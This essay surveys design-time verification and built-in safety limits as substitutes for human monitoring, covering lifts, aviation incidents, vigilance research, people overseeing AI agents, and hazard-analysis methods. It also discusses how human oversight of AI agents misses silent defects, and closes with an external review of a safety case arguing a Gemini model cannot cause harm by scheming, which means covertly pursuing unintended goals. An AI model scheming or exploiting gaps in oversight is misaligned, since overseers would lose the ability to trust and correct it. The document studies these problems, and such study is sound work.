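# Design-time verification and built-in safety limits as substitutes for human monitoring

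## What it means to make a machine safe before it runs

An automated machine carries out its task without a person directing each movement or decision. Examples include lifts, driverless trains, factory robots, insulin pumps, aircraft autopilots, robotaxis and AI agents (programs in which an AI model takes actions on a computer). All of them can do damage, and there are two broad ways to prevent it. One is human monitoring, in which a person watches the system while it runs, ready to step in. The other is for engineers to analyse beforehand how the machine could cause harm, write down what it must and must not do, check the design against that list, and build in limits on speed, force or permitted actions that the machine itself enforces.

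Nearly every machine in service depends on some mixture of built-in safety and human monitoring, and the mixture can change. Attendants once drove passenger lifts and worked the doors by hand, but today passengers ride without one. Whether other machines can also run without a human monitor depends partly on economics, because a monitor must be paid for every hour of operation. It also depends on safety, because a person watching a machine that almost never fails may not be paying close attention when it does.

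### The four jobs of a monitor

A person monitoring a machine has to notice that something has changed, judge whether the change is dangerous, intervene if it is, and then manage the recovery. Recovery means finding the fault, helping anyone who is stuck or hurt, and deciding when the machine may start again. Whether design can replace the monitor is a separate question for each of these four jobs, and the answers differ.

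Sensors can detect danger in place of a person when it depends on something measurable, such as the speed of a lift car, the position of a door or the temperature of a motor. Detection is harder when the danger depends on context, as when a pedestrian at the kerb looks about to step out.

A machine with a fixed threshold applies a judgment that an engineer made years earlier, such as that the brake should come on above a certain speed, and makes no judgment of its own. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "anchor" for the point where human standards enter an autonomous system, and argues that an anchor can shift from runtime to design time. That description seems right. The system still depends on human judgment, but that judgment can only be as good as the engineer's foresight.

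Intervention is easy to automate when one action is nearly always right. For many machines, that action is to cut the power and brake. Engineers call the result a safe state, meaning a condition, often standstill, in which they assume the system causes no harm. Some machines have no convenient safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a robotaxi that stops on a level crossing is not safe.

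Recovery is often the hardest job to automate and the least urgent, so the person who does it does not need to have been watching the machine. A machine can therefore need a technician on call without needing constant monitoring by an operator, which is far more demanding.

### The order of preference in machine safety

Machine designers already rank their options using ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) is an identical national adoption of the 2010 edition. The designer first sets out the limits of the machine, which cover who will use it and for what, in how much space, for how many years, in what temperatures, and with what foreseeable misuse. The designer then lists the hazards and estimates how severe and how probable the harm from each could be. The standard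 is based on the presumption that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if there is no protective measure.

To reduce the risk, the designer must try three kinds of measure in order. The first is inherently safe design, which means choosing the machine's shape, materials, forces and speeds to remove or reduce the hazard. For example, the designer can place two moving parts that could crush a hand far enough apart that the hand fits safely between them, or close enough together that it cannot get in. If inherently safe design is not feasible or not sufficient, the designer adds safeguards, such as a fence, a gate that stops the machine when someone opens it, or a sensor that detects a person in the danger zone. The designer addresses any remaining risk with warnings, instructions and training requirements, but may not use these as a substitute for the other measures.

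ISO 12100 ranks the measures in this order because a property of the machine itself is likely to stay effective, whereas safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The standard cites "experience" for this and gives no data, so the ranking is best read as the settled opinion of a profession. An ISO standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. The scheme includes human supervision only among the measures left to the user, alongside permits to work and protective equipment, and not in the designer's three steps. But where a function is safe only under an operator's permanent, direct control, the standard requires the designer to ensure that the operator is at the controls.

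A speed limit enforced by a controller is harder to classify. The 2010 edition counts it as inherently safe design, along with weak motors and light moving parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, moves control systems to the chapter on safeguards and lists any "limiting device" as a protective device. The draft's classification is better because a controller that holds back a strong motor can fail in several ways, whereas no failure can make a motor strong if it was built too weak to injure anyone. The new edition is not yet in force. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, two drafts were voted down and a third came out for public comment in August 2026.

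### A lift

The EU's Lifts Directive illustrates the ranking. Its *Annex I Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (2014) requires a car that hangs on ropes to have at least two, each with its own anchorage. If a component fails anyway, a device independent of the suspension must prevent free fall. Even if a fully loaded car is travelling at the highest speed the installer anticipates, this device must halt it without slowing it so sharply that passengers are hurt. An overspeed governor usually triggers it. In a common arrangement, a loop of rope turns a wheel as the car travels. Above a preset speed the wheel locks, and the halted rope pulls wedges on the car against the guide rails. The lift must not be able to move unless the fall-prevention device is in its operational position.

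The doors work on a similar principle. An interlock prevents the car from starting unless every landing door is shut and locked, and prevents a landing door from opening while the car is moving outside the landing zone. An overloaded car will not start. If the machinery overheats, the lift finishes the trip in progress but does not respond to new commands.

So the governor, door contacts and load sensor detect unsafe conditions, thresholds chosen in advance determine when to respond, and the lift responds by braking or refusing to start. People still handle recovery. Every car must have a two-way link to a rescue service that works without the normal power supply, enough ventilation for a prolonged stop, and a means of getting trapped passengers out. These requirements evidently exist because the safe state can leave people trapped until someone comes. Other requirements cover cases where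 the ordinary safe state is wrong. In a lift that people may use during a fire, rescue teams must be able to take priority control and keep the car from stopping at certain floors.

The effect of these measures on lift safety is hard to document. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026) found no official statistics on lift accidents. It relied on figures from the manufacturers' association, which show a significant fall in deaths and severe accidents among users and maintenance workers. Those figures do not separate accidents by cause or by the age of the lift, so they are consistent with the design rules working but do not prove it. The directive also leaves maintenance to member states, although a governor that nobody services may not work as designed.

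Lifts are relatively easy to make safe in advance. They have few dangerous quantities, and instruments can measure them. The shaft keeps strangers out, the lift can stop almost anywhere, and stranded passengers can normally wait. Few of these conditions hold for a car on a public road.

### Verification, built-in limits and watching

Design-time verification, built-in limits and human monitoring are often conflated in talk of machines that are "safe by design", but a lift shows how they differ. Design-time verification uses analysis, proof or tests to check, before a system is used, that it meets stated safety requirements. For lift components, one route is examination by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national authority. It studies the drawings, calculations and risk analysis, tests a specimen, and issues a certificate if the design passes. A built-in limit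 is a bound that designers fix before use and the machine enforces while it runs. One example is the overspeed governor, which acts if the car goes too fast, perhaps decades after the examination. Human monitoring would mean having an attendant in the car or at a screen, which an ordinary lift does not have.

The word "monitoring" causes much of the confusion, because in machine safety it often involves no person. ISO 12100 uses "automatic monitoring" for circuits that check whether a safety function still works. A safety function is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk, such as an emergency stop. The circuit detects a fault at once, or through periodic checks before the function is next needed. It can then stop the process, prevent a restart or sound an alarm, and only the alarm needs a person to respond.

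Verification and limits also support each other. Engineers can't rely on a limit until they have verified it, and they may be able to verify a simple limiter even when the controller it surrounds is too complicated to verify. A machine can therefore count as safe by design either because engineers have shown that its controller never issues a dangerous command, or because a verified limiter stops any dangerous command the controller issues.

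### What the guarantee rests on

Any such guarantee has a logical form, which Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement, A₁ to Aₙ are assumptions, and ⊢ means "proves". R belongs to the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An environment assumption is a statement about the world, the users or the hardware that must be true for the argument to hold. A machine with a correct proof can still hurt people if R is the wrong requirement or one of the assumptions is false.

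Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives an example from aviation. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks, and the one in better working order was supposed to be in charge. The one selected had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, and the backup stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby traces this to faulty requirements, so checking the computers against their own detailed requirements would not have exposed it. An automatic monitor could have checked a cruder rule for the whole aircraft, that the pumps should run at least once an hour. Instead, the crew noticed the problem, declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

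The other case, six months later, involved a Boeing 777 near Perth. Its air data unit, which feeds the autopilot, restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby doubted that any direct runtime check of this assumption was feasible, since faulty components are not always detectable. From experience, he expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, though he illustrated this with incidents and did not back it with a count. He also observed that accidents seldom occur under the conditions that designers anticipated.

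Those conditions make up the operating domain: the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which designers built the system. The "limits of the machine" in ISO 12100 are a close relative. For a lift the domain is nearly the same thing as the shaft. For machines that move about and learn from data it takes much more stating, as Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, show with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed. They used a verification tool on a model of the vehicle to check that it would neither lose the pipe nor hit an obstacle. The result depended on six assumptions:

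- the vehicle starts from a state that the verification covered (A1);
- it moves as the model predicts (A2);
- its estimate of the distance to an obstacle has a bounded error (A3);
- so do its estimates of the distance and heading to the pipe (A4);
- it never misses an obstacle (A5);
- it never reports one that is not there (A6).

A strong current can break A2, and murky water can break several of the others at once.

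A broken assumption does not always matter. When the vehicle detects no obstacle, the guarantee needs only A1, A2, A4 and A5. When it detects one, the guarantee needs A3 and A6 instead of A5. (The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, contradicting the paper's own explanation.) Ruchkin and colleagues propose that the vehicle estimate, as it runs, how likely the relevant assumptions are to hold. This would automate part of the work of detecting broken assumptions, but the proposal is a position paper and reports no trial of the complete scheme.

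Automatic checks of this kind are also limited by the information they read. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record inside a system, and only one of them is acceptable, no monitor that reads only that record can certify both correctly. The same problem can occur in a lift. If a mechanic bridges a door contact and forgets to remove the wire, the circuit reads "closed" whether or not the door is closed, and adding more software that reads the same circuit won't reveal the error. The missing information has to come from a second sensor or from somebody who looks at the door.

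### When is the watcher unnecessary?

The central question is under what conditions verification before use and machine-enforced limits make human monitoring unnecessary.

Li and colleagues argue that some checking must always continue during operation. Their argument applies the halting problem to show that, for a class of systems broad enough to include a simulator of every possible program, no algorithm can decide in advance whether each member will keep to its goal forever. This rules out only a single method that works for every system in the class, so an engineer can still prove properties of a particular lift controller with a small number of states. The checker also need not be a person, and Li and colleagues accept that machines can do routine checks once someone has validated them. They reserve for people the authority to set and revise the goal, which a person can exercise without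 continuously monitoring the system.

The conditions therefore have to be settled by evidence, which comes in several kinds. Experiments measure how often, and how late, the human monitors who would be replaced notice a failure. Hazard models map the ways analysts can imagine a system causing harm, and proofs show whether a design meets its specification under stated assumptions. Failure-rate calculations estimate how often a safety function will fail, which standards grade on scales such as performance levels. Measurements on people, such as how much force causes pain, are used to set a robot's limits. Trials test safety filters, which are small trusted programs that block or change the unsafe commands of an untrusted controller. Operating records and accident reports come only after a machine is in use, but they can contain failures that nobody thought to model. Operators' disclosures show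 how many people still support machines that appear to run alone, but only to the extent that operators choose to report it.

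## How well people monitor automated systems

Removing a human monitor makes a machine less safe only to the extent that the monitor was catching failures. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how many failures people catch, first with radar operators and most recently with people supervising AI agents.

### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, the operators missed more the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a blank background and had to respond whenever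 it made a double jump. The hand made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, and a session lasted two hours.

Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes.

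Observers can miss many signals even before their performance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports results from three laboratories. In one, observers detected about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

Those signals came about 30 times an hour, far more often than a mature machine fails. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compares frequent and rare targets. When each 110-second block contained 16 targets, the share that participants missed fell from 29% in the first block to about 17%. When each block contained only two, it rose from 40% to as much as 76% by the final block. With so few targets, the percentage for any one block is unreliable, but the gap between the two conditions persisted from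 the fourth block onwards.

Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. Signal detection theory describes an observer by two measures. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a signal from background, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. In 1963 J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell during a watch, while Broadbent and Gregory found that observers only became more reluctant to report. A third possibility is that observers stop attending to the display for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which a stricter criterion and lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than a loss of sensitivity.

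If that is right, part of the problem is that observers learn how rarely faults occur. A person who has watched a machine run for months without a fault has good reason to expect none today, and is more likely to dismiss an ambiguous sign of one.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Operators often have other work to do while automation handles most faults. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults under these conditions in a simple flight simulation. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to press a key for any fault the software missed. The experimenters warned them that the software was not completely reliable.

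For some participants the software's reliability stayed constant, always catching 14 of the 16 faults for half of them and nine for the other half. For the rest it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. All the participants had been good at spotting faults when they monitored the gauges without automation. With automation, those whose software varied were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose software was constant. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability participants improved but did not catch up with the others.

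People using the less reliable constant software had to catch seven faults in each block instead of two, yet they did no better than people using the more reliable constant software. Their inattention therefore seems to have come more from the software's consistency than from how often it failed. Researchers call this effect automation complacency. It is awkward for designers, who normally want machines to behave consistently.

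Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people's detection of failures began to differ between constant-reliability and variable-reliability automation. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. Complacency seems to depend on competing work, so someone whose only job is to monitor may do better. That person is still subject to the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth's observers showed even though they had no other task.

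Both kinds of software in the 1992 experiment were much less reliable than anything an engineer would put in an aircraft. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation might make the remaining human job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating whatever can be automated. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

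Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long period of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

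Operators' knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator taking over control also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have time for this and must act on minimal information.

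She then considered an operator who only monitors and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong. Citing Mackworth, she said that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The clock data don't support a claim that strong, since observers still detected many signals after two hours. Her conclusion that an automatic alarm should do this job is still reasonable, although someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

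If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

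Most of this is reasoning from a few earlier studies. Another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues tested a short-term version of the claim about skill. Participants did several tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did it by hand again. Their performance was no worse afterwards. But each group had only six people, and we can learn little from ten minutes without practice about what happens over months or years.

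### People overseeing AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents have found problems like those Bainbridge described, but the failures can be harder to see. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it has left its normal range, whereas an AI agent can deliver work that looks finished but is wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In interviews with 12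 other people before the experiment, one said they examined an AI system's work at first but stopped thinking about it once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a record of its actions. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. These figures count the wrong results that remained after supervision, so they do not measure what share of the agent's errors people caught.

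Workload was part of the difficulty. Participants described the agent's explanations and screenshots as long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Checking can also turn into redoing the work. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI system that graded tests tended to grade the tests themselves. Most of them disliked doing this, and it undermined the time savings. Bainbridge had cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

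Even a perfectly attentive reader would miss some errors because the record looks the same whether or not the error is there, as with the bridged door contact in a lift. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 contained a reference to a nonexistent work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from errors that reviewers miss. It argues that people need to supervise agents more closely while the agents are running, because reviewing finished output is unreliable and testers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. This limit of testing is a serious problem for design-time verification, but it shows only that something has to check the agent during operation. The experiments above give little reason to assume that a person will do it well.

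### What people catch that machines miss

The main reply to this pessimism is that experiments on missed signals measure only part of what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an "indispensable asset" and that few of the usual remedies for human error would work without it. Bainbridge similarly argued that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants depend on operators to fill the gaps. The Airbus crew filled such a gap when they noticed that fuel was not reaching the engines, a fault that both fuel computers had failed to report.

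The published record probably understates how often people prevent harm, because accidents prompt investigations but a problem that an operator corrects early may leave nothing to investigate. Measuring the difference would require better records of ordinary operation.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counts the corrections made in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person's catches of errors introduced by someone else made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. These figures leave out any error that everyone missed, and they come from working experiments with no comparison group. Still, the experiments suggest that a person can add a different kind of check even when the agents catch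 more errors overall.

Job conditions and training also affect how well people monitor. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people also do better when signals are louder, brighter or longer, and when they can both see and hear them. Training with frequent signals improves later performance even when signals become rare. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline.

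Better displays have helped less with AI agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. These estimates are rough with so few participants, but the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such an interface before relying on it.

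### Which of the monitor's jobs people do well

Noticing that something has changed is the job people do worst of the monitor's four, at least when failures are rare and there is no signal that one has occurred. Automation can make changes harder to notice, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The programming experiment supports her advice, since the same people who missed silent defects had little trouble once a check failed visibly.

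People have mixed success at judging whether a change is dangerous. They can use knowledge that the machine lacks to recognise that a result makes no sense. They do badly when they cannot see the relevant fact, or when the machine makes decisions faster than they can follow.

Whether people can intervene successfully depends largely on how much time they have. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was acceptable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised frequently on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. She said nobody should build a process if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Drivers at speed often have only seconds to react,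 and the safety driver reacted too late in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona.

People are best suited to recovery, because it often allows time to think and may involve a fault that nobody predicted. This claim rests mostly on argument, because the experiments measured detection far more than repair or rescue. Successful recovery also depends on training. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies. She also recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift to maintain their skills.

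## Modelling how a system could cause harm

Hazard analysis is the systematic attempt to think of possible failures before the machine runs. Engineers write safety requirements, prove properties and set limits only for the hazards they know about, so their later work depends on the list this analysis produces.

A car's automatic emergency brake is a convenient example for comparing the main methods. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version in which a radar and a camera detect obstacles ahead. A collision controller uses their signals and readings such as the car's speed to estimate the risk of a crash, and warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, a second controller applies the brakes and a third reduces the engine's torque.

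### Starting from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. The analyst records each component's purpose, how and why it could fail, and what the failure would do to the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number of up to 125. (The detection scale printed in the paper runs the other way, probably by mistake, which would make easily detected failures count as riskier.) For the emergency brake, a failed switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

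The multiplication can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. An attacker's device posing as one of the car's sensors got the maximum severity of 5 but a total of only 15, because the analyst thought it improbable. Erroneous radar and camera signals had a severity of 3 but a total of 18, so anyone working down the list by total score would deal with them first.

FMEA also examines failures one at a time, so it will show what happens if the radar fails, but not if the radar and camera fail together.

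### Starting from the accident

Fault tree analysis shows how causes can combine to produce an unwanted event. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. The tree ends in basic events, such as the failure of a single part. The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the unwanted event.

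Suppose that either of the emergency brake's sensors is enough to detect an obstacle. A simplified tree is then:

no braking = (radar fails AND camera fails) OR controller fails

The system has two minimal cut sets: the two sensors together, and the controller alone. Suppose each sensor fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the car needs to brake). If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together in 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or once in a million. If the controller fails once in 100,000 demands, the whole system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000, and the controller causes about nine-tenths of those failures.

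Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The calculation becomes:

- shared causes: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- separate failures that coincide: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- total: about 0.000051

Both sensors now fail together on about 5 in 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times as often as before. These joint failures account for more than four-fifths of the system's failures, replacing the controller as the main cause. Adding a third sensor on the same power supply would barely help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Reducing the proportion of sensor failures that have a shared cause from 5% to 1% would cut the joint failure rate to about 1.1 in 100,000 demands.

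The result therefore depends heavily on the 5%, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. The analyst must also know that the shared cause exists. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and one malfunction also cut power to the system meant to clear the smoke.

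Fault tree arithmetic is also limited because it treats failures as random. That assumption fits a worn relay reasonably well, but not a programming mistake, which makes the software go wrong every time the same conditions arise.

### Starting from the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether a hazard would arise in any of four cases:

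- the controller does not give the command;
- it gives the command when doing so is unsafe;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops the command too soon or continues it too long.

The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe command. Sometimes a part has failed, but often the controller's internal picture of the situation, which STPA calls its process model, is wrong or incomplete.

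An analyst who asks these questions about the emergency brake considers unnecessary braking as well as failure to brake. Sulaman and colleagues examined 14 commands and signals this way and derived 22 hazards. STPA has no step for calculating how probable the hazards are, so a designer who needs to know whether two sensors are enough still needs the fault tree.

### Hazards with nothing broken

A system can be dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. A radar may correctly detect a strong echo from a metal sign above the road, and the controller may mistake the sign for a stationary vehicle and brake. A fault tree built only from component failures would omit this event. Adding a second sensor helps only if it does not misread the same scene. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind.

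Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The moving ferries triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the disabled cars. The device worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a similar omission. Its software requirements didn't mention that unfolding the legs would produce false landing signals, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres up.

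Machine learning makes these hazards harder to analyse. Engineers do not write the rules a trained image recogniser follows, so they cannot check each rule for cases where it would give the wrong answer. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report from an expert seminar, calls ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" on assessing machine learning. It also points out that safety is a property of the whole system, so a recogniser's accuracy does not by itself show whether a car is safe. For example, failing to detect an obstacle may matter little at walking pace but kill someone on a motorway.

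### What different methods find

The evidence on STPA is less favourable than Leveson and Thomas suggest. They claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost.

Sulaman and colleagues compared their 22 STPA hazards with 21 from an FMEA of the same emergency brake. Thirteen of the FMEA entries matched eleven of the STPA hazards, because two STPA hazards each covered two entries. Another eleven hazards appeared only in the STPA list and eight only in the FMEA list, making 30 distinct hazards in all. Unwanted braking was only in the STPA list, while the failed switches between manual and automatic braking and the attacker's fake sensor were only in the FMEA list.

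Neither list contained a human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system involves little human input. But the driver is supposed to respond to the warning before the car brakes, and the experiments on automation complacency suggest that a driver could come to rely on the car instead.

A different analyst carried out each analysis, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst did not list unwanted braking, but FMEA can cover it, since the paper uses false brake activation as an example when explaining how the method works.

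Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a more controlled comparison with 21 students in three groups. Each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three different systems, one per method: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. STPA took longest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. It also produced the most safety requirements, 44% of the total against 33% and 23%. These percentages are shares of all the requirements the students wrote, so they do not show what proportion of the requirements that matter each method found, although the paper calls them "recall".

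The students' coverage of different types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing inputs or wrong outputs, is more informative. On average, students using STPA covered 70% of all the types found with the three methods, compared with 63% for FMEA and 40% for fault trees. The participants were beginners, and only one group applied each method to each system, so the exact ranking may not hold for professionals.

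Comparing lists cannot reveal a hazard missing from all of them. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a better test. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. They then compared the findings of both methods with problems that had emerged in service, which neither group of analysts had known about. The participants concluded that STPA had found real flaws that the standard methods had missed. This is encouraging, but the findings are the participants' own judgements, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

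Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite an earlier study by Leveson and colleagues, which reanalysed the aircraft wheel brake example in ARP 4761, an aviation guideline on safety assessment. Using STPA, Leveson's team found hazards that the guideline's process had missed, particularly ones involving software, people and operations. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, accepted that the traditional methods needed improvement but was wary of generalising too far from one example.

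Taken together, these studies support using STPA for systems with a lot of software. They give no support to using it alone.

### Why no list is known to be complete

A reviewer can check that the analyst asked all four STPA questions about every command in the diagram. But the method cannot show that the diagram includes every command, or that the analyst recognised every situation in which a command would be dangerous. Fault trees have the same weakness, because the calculated probability leaves out any cause missing from the tree.

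Enlarging the model usually reveals more hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes extending STPA to cover how developers build a machine-learning component and what its internal functions do. In its own comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version found, but the extended version was more complex and took longer. Such extensions have no obvious point at which they would stop revealing new hazards.

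The overlap between two hazard lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The FMEA of the emergency brake contained 19 distinct hazards, and STPA had found 11 of them, or 58%. If STPA found 58% of all hazards, its 22 would imply a total of about 38, eight more than the two methods found together. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The calculation assumes that the two analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. If both analysts tended to notice the obvious hazards, the true total would be higher.

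### Safety cases and how reviewers attack them

Practitioners generally accept that they cannot prove a hazard list complete. One response is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a top-level claim into smaller ones until each is supported by something checkable, such as a test result. Setting out the whole argument lets other people look for gaps.

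*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) criticised a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case was an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It had two main premises. The first was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way. The second was that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

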